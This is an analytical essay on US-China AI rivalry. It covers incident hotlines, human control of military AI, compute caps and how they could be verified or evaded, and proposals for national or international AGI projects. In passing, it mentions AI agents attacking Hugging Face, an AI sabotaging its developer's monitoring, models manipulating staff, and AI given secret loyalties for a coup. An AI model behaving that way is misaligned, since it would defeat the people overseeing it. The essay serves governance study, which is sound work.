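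In the earlier example, China attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 90% chance that it would use it to trample China. The combined chance is about 38%, so China attacks. If American measures lower only the last figure, from 90% to 70%, the combined chance falls to about 29% and China waits. But if China were certain of the first two points, the United States would have to lower the last figure below 30%.

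China does seem to have such doubts. According to IAPS, influential people there appear more sceptical than influential Americans about what large language models can lead to. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case an American promise would have to hold only until then.

But those doubts could disappear quickly. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion would make a decisive American advantage look much more likely, and a promise that had been enough a month earlier might no longer prevent an attack. Congress would need time to pass new war-powers laws, and engineers to develop guarantees that China could check. The United States would therefore have to start while the danger still looked doubtful, when its leaders would have the least reason to accept the limits.

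## Agreements between governments and how they could be checked

A promise of restraint binds only the country that makes it, while an agreement requires both countries to give something up and lets each stop complying if the other cheats. Under an agreement, China would depend less on American goodwill, provided it could detect cheating before it fell too far behind to respond. Possible agreements range from a hotline to a worldwide ban, and the more ambitious ones are generally harder to check.

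| Agreement | Fear it would reduce | What it would leave | What each side would need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | That an AI accident is a deliberate attack | The race itself | Almost nothing |
| Exchange on testing | That the rival is careless about dangerous models | Competition to build more capable ones | Whether test results are genuine |
| Human control of weapons | That a machine will start or widen a war | Wars that people choose to start | Software in weapons and command centres |
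| Limits on training or on AI-run AI research | That the rival will suddenly pull far ahead | The existing gap, and gains from better methods | Chips, data centres and what runs on them |
| Halt to superintelligence | That anyone will gain a decisive advantage or lose control | A strong temptation to cheat, and disputes over when to end the halt | All of these, and research as well |

The United States and China have agreed on a hotline and discussed testing. According to the American government, they have also accepted a principle about human control of weapons. Neither has publicly proposed to the other anything like what the last two rows describe.

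### Hotlines and exchanges on testing

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft taking off in the Mediterranean were going to help the ship.

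An AI hotline could do the same when an AI system does something its owner never intended. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the American government had ordered the attack. American officials could call quickly to offer another explanation and some technical evidence for it, though they could make the same call if their government had ordered the attack.

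The plan for a hotline grew out of Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing, which led to talks on AI in September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports, one of China's main complaints. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held a round of AI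 talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept the term "AI".

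The difference in names probably does little harm, since the American term covers all AI. A bigger problem is that neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that what each side would have to tell the other is also unclear. A stolen model, or an AI system that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring, might or might not count as an incident. A government that preferred to stay silent could say that nothing had qualified as one.

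A communication channel also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This work could matter more than the AI channel if an incident involved their armed forces.

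Exchanges on testing could go further, because they might change how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include ways to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In the race game, two governments race by mistake if they underestimate the shared danger, and a test that both could repeat would give them the same evidence. But a good test for dangerous hacking skills also helps a developer train those skills. Each side will also use the meetings to learn about the other. Former officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China could reasonably respond by sharing less in the talks.

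In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue, what to discuss next", 2026), Gilad Abiri observes that an incident channel helps only once something has gone wrong, and wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would require domestic rules that Trump has resisted. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

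The governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China supports the bilateral talks but wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This disagreement would obstruct a worldwide ban, but it need not obstruct a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

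### Whether the November round took place

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and talked about AI. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a round of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin still described the next exchange as set for November.

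There is therefore no good public evidence that a separate round took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' meeting may have replaced it. Neither government seems to have published an agreed test or a definition of an incident. The clearest result from Shenzhen was about weapons.

### Human control of weapons

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In Xinhua's more general account, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions.

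In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the agreement between Trump and Xi covers much more than that, but it rests on one minister's interview. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

The principle addresses a real danger, that one country's automated system could mistake an exercise for an attack and fire. Leaders also have reason to follow it, since few would want a machine to start a war they had not ordered. But "involved" can mean very little. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, and one officer approving them all would have had less than 90 seconds for each. It is also unclear whether a large cyberattack counts as a major military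 operation.

Compliance would be very hard to check. A software update can turn a drone that waits for approval before striking into one that doesn't, so an inspection would prove little about how the drone would behave later. A government could keep evidence such as records of who approved each strike, but its rival could not easily tell whether the records were complete.

The principle does nothing about the race to build better AI either. The two governments are cooperating a little on accidents but competing as hard as before on capability. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding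 hands and briefly hugging while their disputes over chips remained unresolved.

### Limits on training and on AI-run research

If China fears that the United States will suddenly pull far ahead, an agreement has to limit how fast both countries' AI improves. The simplest proposal caps the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. Governments like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and large training runs need a lot of equipment.

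In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ therefore looks weak, because it would have allowed all of those models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a foreign government relying on those estimates might not have known which models were under the limit.

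Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer still using 10²⁶ operations in two years could do what would take 36 times as many today. The governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would need to know how quickly algorithms were improving, and a developer with the best secret algorithms would gain the most if everyone else complied.

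Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to try out their ideas. A limit on all the computing power a developer uses, including for experiments, should therefore slow progress more than a limit on any single training run.

Governments could also restrict AI-run research directly. They might require a person to approve each experiment, or cap the computing power that AI systems may use to design their successors. Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement is a proposal of this kind. Such restrictions target the intelligence explosion itself, but they are hard to enforce. A model does similar work on the same chips whether it is fixing code for a bank or for its own successor, and a person who approves hundreds of experiments a day may not review any of them properly.

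Either limit would also tend to preserve the present gap, so China would have to accept staying months behind unless the agreement let it catch up. China might catch up by copying American models, which takes much less computing power than developing new ones, and the United States would have to accept that possibility.

### How each side could check the other

Suppose the two governments capped training at 10²⁶ operations anyway. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a typical large run. A developer would need about 29,000 of them to reach the cap in 100 days.

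Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could register each chip at the factory and record where it goes. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a country had moved 1% of its registered chips to a secret site, a check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Sampling cannot find chips that were never on the register. In a 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for several training runs of 10²⁶ operations if the chips were as good as H100s. China also makes its own chips, which Bessent thinks are probably many years behind, but a register would still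 have to cover Chinese factories.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. With cooling, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment. But from outside, a training run looks much like an ordinary cloud service. A developer could also divide the work among several buildings and lose some efficiency, or use a tenth as many chips for ten times as long. Lower caps would be harder to check, because a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 chips for 100 days, and these would fit in an office building.

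Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training. An inspector who found a snapshot would ask which run it came from, then repeat a short part of that run to see whether it produced the same result. If it did, the developer could not easily have disguised a large run as several small ones.

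The method works best for the kind of training that was typical in 2023. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. During this training, the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers. An inspector who repeats the calculations would also see trade secrets, unless the checking happens inside a machine that both governments trust.

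Hardware guarantees are an attempt to build that machine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a design in which an extra processor sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and monitors what the chip does. The processor could confirm to a foreign government that a run had stayed below the cap without revealing anything else, or it could block a forbidden run. The guarantees are flexible because the participating governments could jointly approve new rules, which the processors would enforce. That might help as algorithms improve, since governments could tighten the cap without replacing the hardware.

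Nobody has yet shown that such a device could withstand a government with years to attack it and full control of the building, and millions of existing chips lack it. Even if the engineering worked, trust would be a problem. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building in any backdoors. The regulators would be at least as suspicious of a chip whose stated purpose was to report on them. The two governments would probably have to inspect the design together and watch the factories that made it.

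Resident inspectors could interview staff, look for unregistered equipment and notice when an explanation made no sense, but they could not find a secret project in a military laboratory that the government refused to open.

The last resource is intelligence from satellites, intercepted messages and informants, which can point to sites that nobody declared. The 1972 nuclear arms agreements banned both superpowers from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding forces in ways that impeded verification. An AI agreement could similarly ban hiding data centres. But intelligence produces false alarms, and a government that learns of cheating from a spy may be unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

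*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check. Some would be built into chips or attached to them, and others would rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Much of the technology still has to be built and tested. Combining checks would help because if three independent checks each missed half of all violations, only one in eight would escape all three. But a completely secret site could defeat most of the checks at once, so their failures would not really be independent.

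The speed of checks also matters. The average American lead is about seven months, so a check that took a year to expose cheating could come too late.

### How inspectors told legal missiles from banned ones

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and let inspectors check the lists and watch the destruction. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

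It was harder to make sure that nobody was building new ones. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked very similar. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory for as long as 13 years. They watched the gate day and night and measured any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. They could also use an X-ray machine to examine the second stage, which differed between the two missiles. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah.

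In March 1990 the Soviet Union moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting American inspectors X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how the X-ray machine should work. The inspectors were permanently stationed at the gate, so the Americans knew about the problem at once and could ask for an explanation before it became a crisis. Diplomats settled the dispute, and the inspections continued.

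The arrangement protected secrets because the inspectors could watch what left the factory without going inside. A data centre has no close equivalent to the factory gate, because a finished model can leave as a computer file through the same cables that carry customers' messages. Inspectors may have a partial substitute in watching the connections between groups of chips, or insisting on slow ones. Chips working on one large training run normally exchange far more data with one another than they need to when serving customers. New training methods that needed less communication would weaken this check.

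Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but the treaty remained in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. By then there were no routine inspections that could have helped settle the dispute, although inspectors at Votkinsk might not have seen a cruise missile made elsewhere.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

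*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete halt might require. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could kill everyone. Under its proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that stopped developing more dangerous AI until someone could show how to do it safely. People could keep using existing AI systems.

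The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the cap in the earlier example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need monitoring. Developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a registered facility, and the coalition would monitor chip production.

The figure of sixteen chips has some basis, since one hidden group of that size could not break the main limit quickly. At the speed assumed above, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups working together could do it in 18 days if they lost no efficiency. They would lose some in practice, but the coalition would still need informants and intelligence to guard against this risk.

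The draft also restricts research, because otherwise a limit on computing power would not last. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, developers could make up for a hundredfold cut in computing power in about two and a half years. The coalition would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. This ban would be harder to check than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because a few researchers with a whiteboard can work on a better algorithm almost anywhere. Enforcement would have to rely on laws, interviews and whistleblowers, and on researchers' eventual need for chips to test their ideas.

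A country suspected of cheating would first face questions and inspections. If these failed, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, use force against it, even in a country that had never joined. The final steps resemble the threats made under MAIM, except that many governments would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden. That might make an attack look more legitimate to other countries, but it would not make attacking a nuclear power much safer.

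Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. They thought it would be technically sufficient if it began at once, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. This may already be happening, judging by Kaplan's figures, published about a year later. The agreement would also require sacrifices even if everyone complied. Developers would give up much of the return on their investment, scientists would have to abandon research that is legal today, and the world might wait longer for medicines that better AI could have found. The inspectorate would also have great power over a technology that many people depend on.

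Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably prefer a hotline and better testing, while someone who puts it at 50% might accept almost any restriction that worked. If the great powers trusted the draft, it would remove more of the tension between them than any lesser agreement, but a country that secretly broke it would have no competitors in developing superintelligence. Some people propose reducing the temptation to cheat by having rivals build advanced AI in a joint international project.

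### Why cooperation may have to wait

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are so difficult to control by treaty. Arms control requires enough information to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes a country's other secrets. Whether this is possible depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and inspections expose more when the technology is deeply integrated. When both are true, there may be no agreement that states would accept and could also check.

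AI is much harder to control by treaty than missiles were, because the same chips may serve a hospital in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. With missiles, an X-ray could distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20, and a missile factory had little to do with ordinary commerce.

If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments might do better to begin with behaviour that others can see, such as answering a hotline. They could also try to change the technology so that inspections reveal less about its other uses. For example, developers could do their largest training runs in separate buildings with no other customers, where inspectors would not see work done for hospitals or armies. Hardware guarantees have the same purpose, so optimists and sceptics disagree largely about whether engineers can build them and persuade two hostile governments to trust them.

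Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has argued that serious cooperation on AI may come only after a crisis. There is some precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, after years of slow negotiations. A frightening accident with AI could similarly make governments more willing to accept limits.

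But a crisis could also push the two countries apart. If AI agents crippled a city's power supply and each government blamed the other, officials who wanted talks might lose their influence. The test ban also benefited from research before the crisis on detecting explosions. It allowed underground tests, partly because the two governments could not agree on the inspections needed to check a complete ban. Hardware guarantees would take years to design and install, so governments that waited for an AI crisis might likewise have to settle for an agreement they could already check.

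## Putting advanced AI development into one government-led project

A government that signed any of these agreements would have to make its own developers comply. Some people think the surest way is to have a single developer, led by the government. If the United States paused such a project, no American competitor could continue the work. Security staff would have one set of models to protect, and American negotiators would know what the country's most advanced AI could do. A rival country would have only one organisation to watch.

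The two best-known American proposals rely on some of these points, but both aim mainly at winning.

### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast. He expected Washington to react to AI as late and as suddenly as it had to Covid-19, which many people dismissed in early 2020, only weeks before Congress was spending trillions of dollars on it. The government would not necessarily nationalise anything. The leading companies might merge "voluntarily", or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the state, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

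Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas democracies have long experience of controlling armies. He also thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. In one example, safety tests give unclear results, and officials are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A regulator used to spending years on safety standards would be badly placed to make that decision.

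Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI the first of its ten key recommendations to Congress. Its *2024 Executive Summary* describes AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI. Under the recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Neither measure would merge the companies, so despite its name, the programme could pay several developers to go faster without centralising their work.

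Neither proposal offers China much of a way out of a race. The Commission's recommendation contains nothing about slowing down or negotiating. Aschenbrenner would have the US share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that give up their own projects, and promise not to use it offensively against them. But they would have to trust a country that was already pulling ahead, which is the commitment problem again. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the case for racing assumes that a rival is racing or soon will be. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak, but an American project named after the Manhattan Project might persuade it to start.

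By December 2026 the government had not set up such a project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026), but Trump has since told AI companies to police themselves. Other people want public ownership for domestic reasons. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs should not control something that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) replies that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control.

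### Competition between American companies

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note they describe as rough. They consider racing between Western projects, racing with China, information security and the concentration of power.

A merger would clearly reduce racing between American companies. If each developer has a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous system, as in an earlier example, five independent developers would have about a 23% chance of at least one such mistake, while one equally careful project would have a 5% chance.

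The benefit could be smaller, because developers use similar methods and tests, so their mistakes may not be independent. Several developers also have more chances than one to find a good safety technique, which the others can copy. Hadshar and Davidson add that teams inside one project might still race each other, and that competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. They think regulation could probably control much of the remaining danger, but concede that good regulation is hard to write for risks that nobody understands well.

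Rendall and colleagues observe that a state can sometimes regulate a race to the bottom within its borders, but that regulating one between states is much harder. A merger would therefore mainly address domestic competition, which American law could already regulate, while the race with China would continue.

### How China might respond

The United States might lengthen its lead over China by pooling its companies' chips and researchers. A longer lead could ease the pressure to race later and let the country slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers or spending more.

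Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI, China is 31 months away, and a merger makes American progress 25% faster.

| What happens | Months until American AGI | Months until Chinese AGI | American lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| Merger, and China does not respond | 19.2 | 31 | 11.8 |
| Merger, and China goes 10% faster | 19.2 | 28.2 | 9.0 |
| Merger, and China goes 25% faster | 19.2 | 24.8 | 5.6 |

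China would have to speed up by only about 18% to cancel the gain, because it has further to go and so any given increase in speed saves it more months. Both countries would then reach AGI sooner, with no extra time to make it safe. The merger might not even speed up American work, because Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. If the project were 10% slower than the separate companies, the lead would shrink to about 4.3 months even if China's pace stayed the same.

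With a longer lead, American officials might feel able to relax, but Chinese officials would see a larger shift in power coming, which makes a preventive attack tempting. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan as one way China might try to slow a national project.

Even with a long lead, the American government might not pause. It would have told voters and Congress that it needed the project to beat China, so stopping short of the goal would be politically difficult. Rendall and colleagues think officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. Hadshar and Davidson call the project's overall effect on the race unclear, but their best guess is that the project would make the race worse.

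### Keeping the models secure

Security is one of Aschenbrenner's main arguments for a government project. He thinks private companies probably could not protect their models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, since this would require vetted staff, physically secure data centres and close help from intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer. It also warns that a national project would not be easy to secure.

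A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than they did. The government could instead supply strong security to several companies, or require them to have it.

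Hadshar and Davidson conclude that models would be harder to steal from a single project, but that China would want to steal them more. They therefore expect a merger to help more against terrorists and weaker states than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. China is also the potential thief that American officials worry about most.

### Who would control the project

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no domestic competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could, since those companies would have to share one president's attention. A small group might use the project to stage a coup, perhaps by giving the AI secret loyalties, so that it appeared to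 serve everyone but obeyed one person.

Aschenbrenner replies that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to. The country relies on courts, elections, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent this, rather than on letting private companies own nuclear arsenals. He thinks these institutions are much more trustworthy than a company's board. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, whereas even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

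That answer depends partly on the fact that a general who ordered a coup would need thousands of soldiers to cooperate. AI could remove this protection, because a general with enough obedient AI systems might not need the soldiers. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and sees a danger in giving one person so much responsibility in either case. Giving the decision to a president instead of a chief executive would make it more legitimate but would not remove this danger.

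A single project could have legal limits on its activities, independent oversight and a duty to sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would survive once the project became very powerful. A company that faces competitors has to sell good products to stay in business, but a monopoly would do so only as long as the government insisted.

Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably "net bad", though they call the question very unclear. They could be wrong if only one project could be made secure, or if China could not respond effectively. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer developers. Hadshar and Davidson think how well a project is run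 matters more than the number of projects.

### A national project that could stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a well-run national project might look like, but takes no side on whether the United States should have one. Its central recommendation is that the project should always be able to give up the goal of building AGI quickly.

Any engineer who saw signs of immediate danger could order a halt to a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. An on-call colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

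The project would also stop at fixed points, such as before training a model and before using it inside the project. To continue, its staff would have to convince a supermajority of a civilian board that the next step was safe. Congress would give the board binding authority, which the panel of physicists that advised the government on the atomic bomb in 1945 lacked. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can make a convincing safety case for very advanced systems by the time developers can train them, and so expects pauses to be necessary.

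Two other features concern rival states. A team separate from the developers would track China's progress, so that people who wanted to go faster could not exaggerate the threat. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The team would also have a plan ready for telling China if the American project paused, showing it evidence of the danger and starting treaty talks. Meanwhile, a national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with a treaty, possibly together with other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment in 1988 on detecting underground nuclear tests.

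These features would make a national project a better starting point for an agreement than the one the Commission proposed. But they would do less to ease China's fear of how the United States would use AI that worked perfectly. The board would decide only whether a system was technically safe, and could not prevent the president from using a safe system to threaten another country.

### One body that trains and many companies that sell

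Hadshar and Davidson suggest another variant, in which a central body would do only pre-training (the initial training of a general model on huge amounts of data) and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them to particular tasks and compete for customers.

Centralising only pre-training would end domestic competition to train ever larger models without giving one organisation control of every AI product. But a government could later relax the limits on the central body, which would still hold the best models. The arrangement would also leave out reinforcement learning after pre-training, a growing part of the race that now accounts for much of developers' progress. Companies could compete dangerously at that stage unless the central body controlled it too, but extending its control would make it more like an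 ordinary monopoly.

The arrangement alone would do little to reassure China, because the Pentagon could hire one of the companies to adapt a model for military use or ask the central body for the original.

### MacAskill's international project

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of countries share control of a project to build AGI, so that no single country ends up with superintelligence. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Others could join later, including China and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei").

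| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, whether or not they join | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

Countries would vote according to their shares, and companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what principles the AI should follow and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block a major decision alone, and any four of the other founders could block one together. China could not block one by itself even if it bought the whole 23%.

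The founders would have physical safeguards as well. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted models, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept the switches, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

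The United States would give up some control in return for money, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its partners could also pressure it. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that chipmakers need. MacAskill thinks such threats would become much more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

Countries outside the project would receive a share of its profits, access to some of its AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. To stay in good standing, they would have to refrain from attacking members and get permission before training models with more than 10²⁷ operations. That limit would not give the project a monopoly today. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth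 of that. Developers outside the project could therefore stay close to the frontier unless the project lowered the limit.

The promise would be more credible than one from the United States alone, because eight other governments might object if the United States broke it. But all eight are American allies or close partners, and a joint monopoly could frighten China more than a purely American one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) concedes that countries left out might steal models, neglect safety or attack data centres. China probably couldn't treat the project as a way out of the rivalry unless it had enough votes to block major decisions, and the founders would be reluctant to give it that many.

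MacAskill tentatively favours the idea but has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI that does what people intend.

### Whether a state needs to own AI or only control it

A state can make treaties and command its armed forces whether or not it owns an AI project. Ownership would make an off-ramp more credible only if it added something to these powers, most likely speed. If AI research were moving ten times faster than it does today, a regulator that needed three months to investigate a company, order it to stop and defend the order in court would allow thirty months of progress at today's pace. A government that owned the project could stop it the same day. It would also learn about breakthroughs from its own staff, so it could tell China more reliably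 what it had and had not built.

But a government can act quickly without owning the project if the law allows it. In March 2019 American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX airliners with an emergency order, although the government owned neither Boeing nor the airlines. Congress could similarly let an official halt a private training run at once and leave the courts to review the decision afterwards. The regulators acted only after two crashes, and after many other countries had grounded the plane. A government therefore also has to be willing to use such a power, and owning an AI project would not make it more willing.

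International inspection does not depend on public ownership either. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects both privately run and state-run nuclear power plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar agency that would monitor AI companies and eventually audit their data centres. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that armies have long depended on electricity, steel and computing, which governments have mostly bought rather than produced. Nuclear weapons are an exception, but Aschenbrenner notes that private companies help to make even their components. A government could likewise reserve the most dangerous military uses of AI for itself and leave the rest of the industry private.

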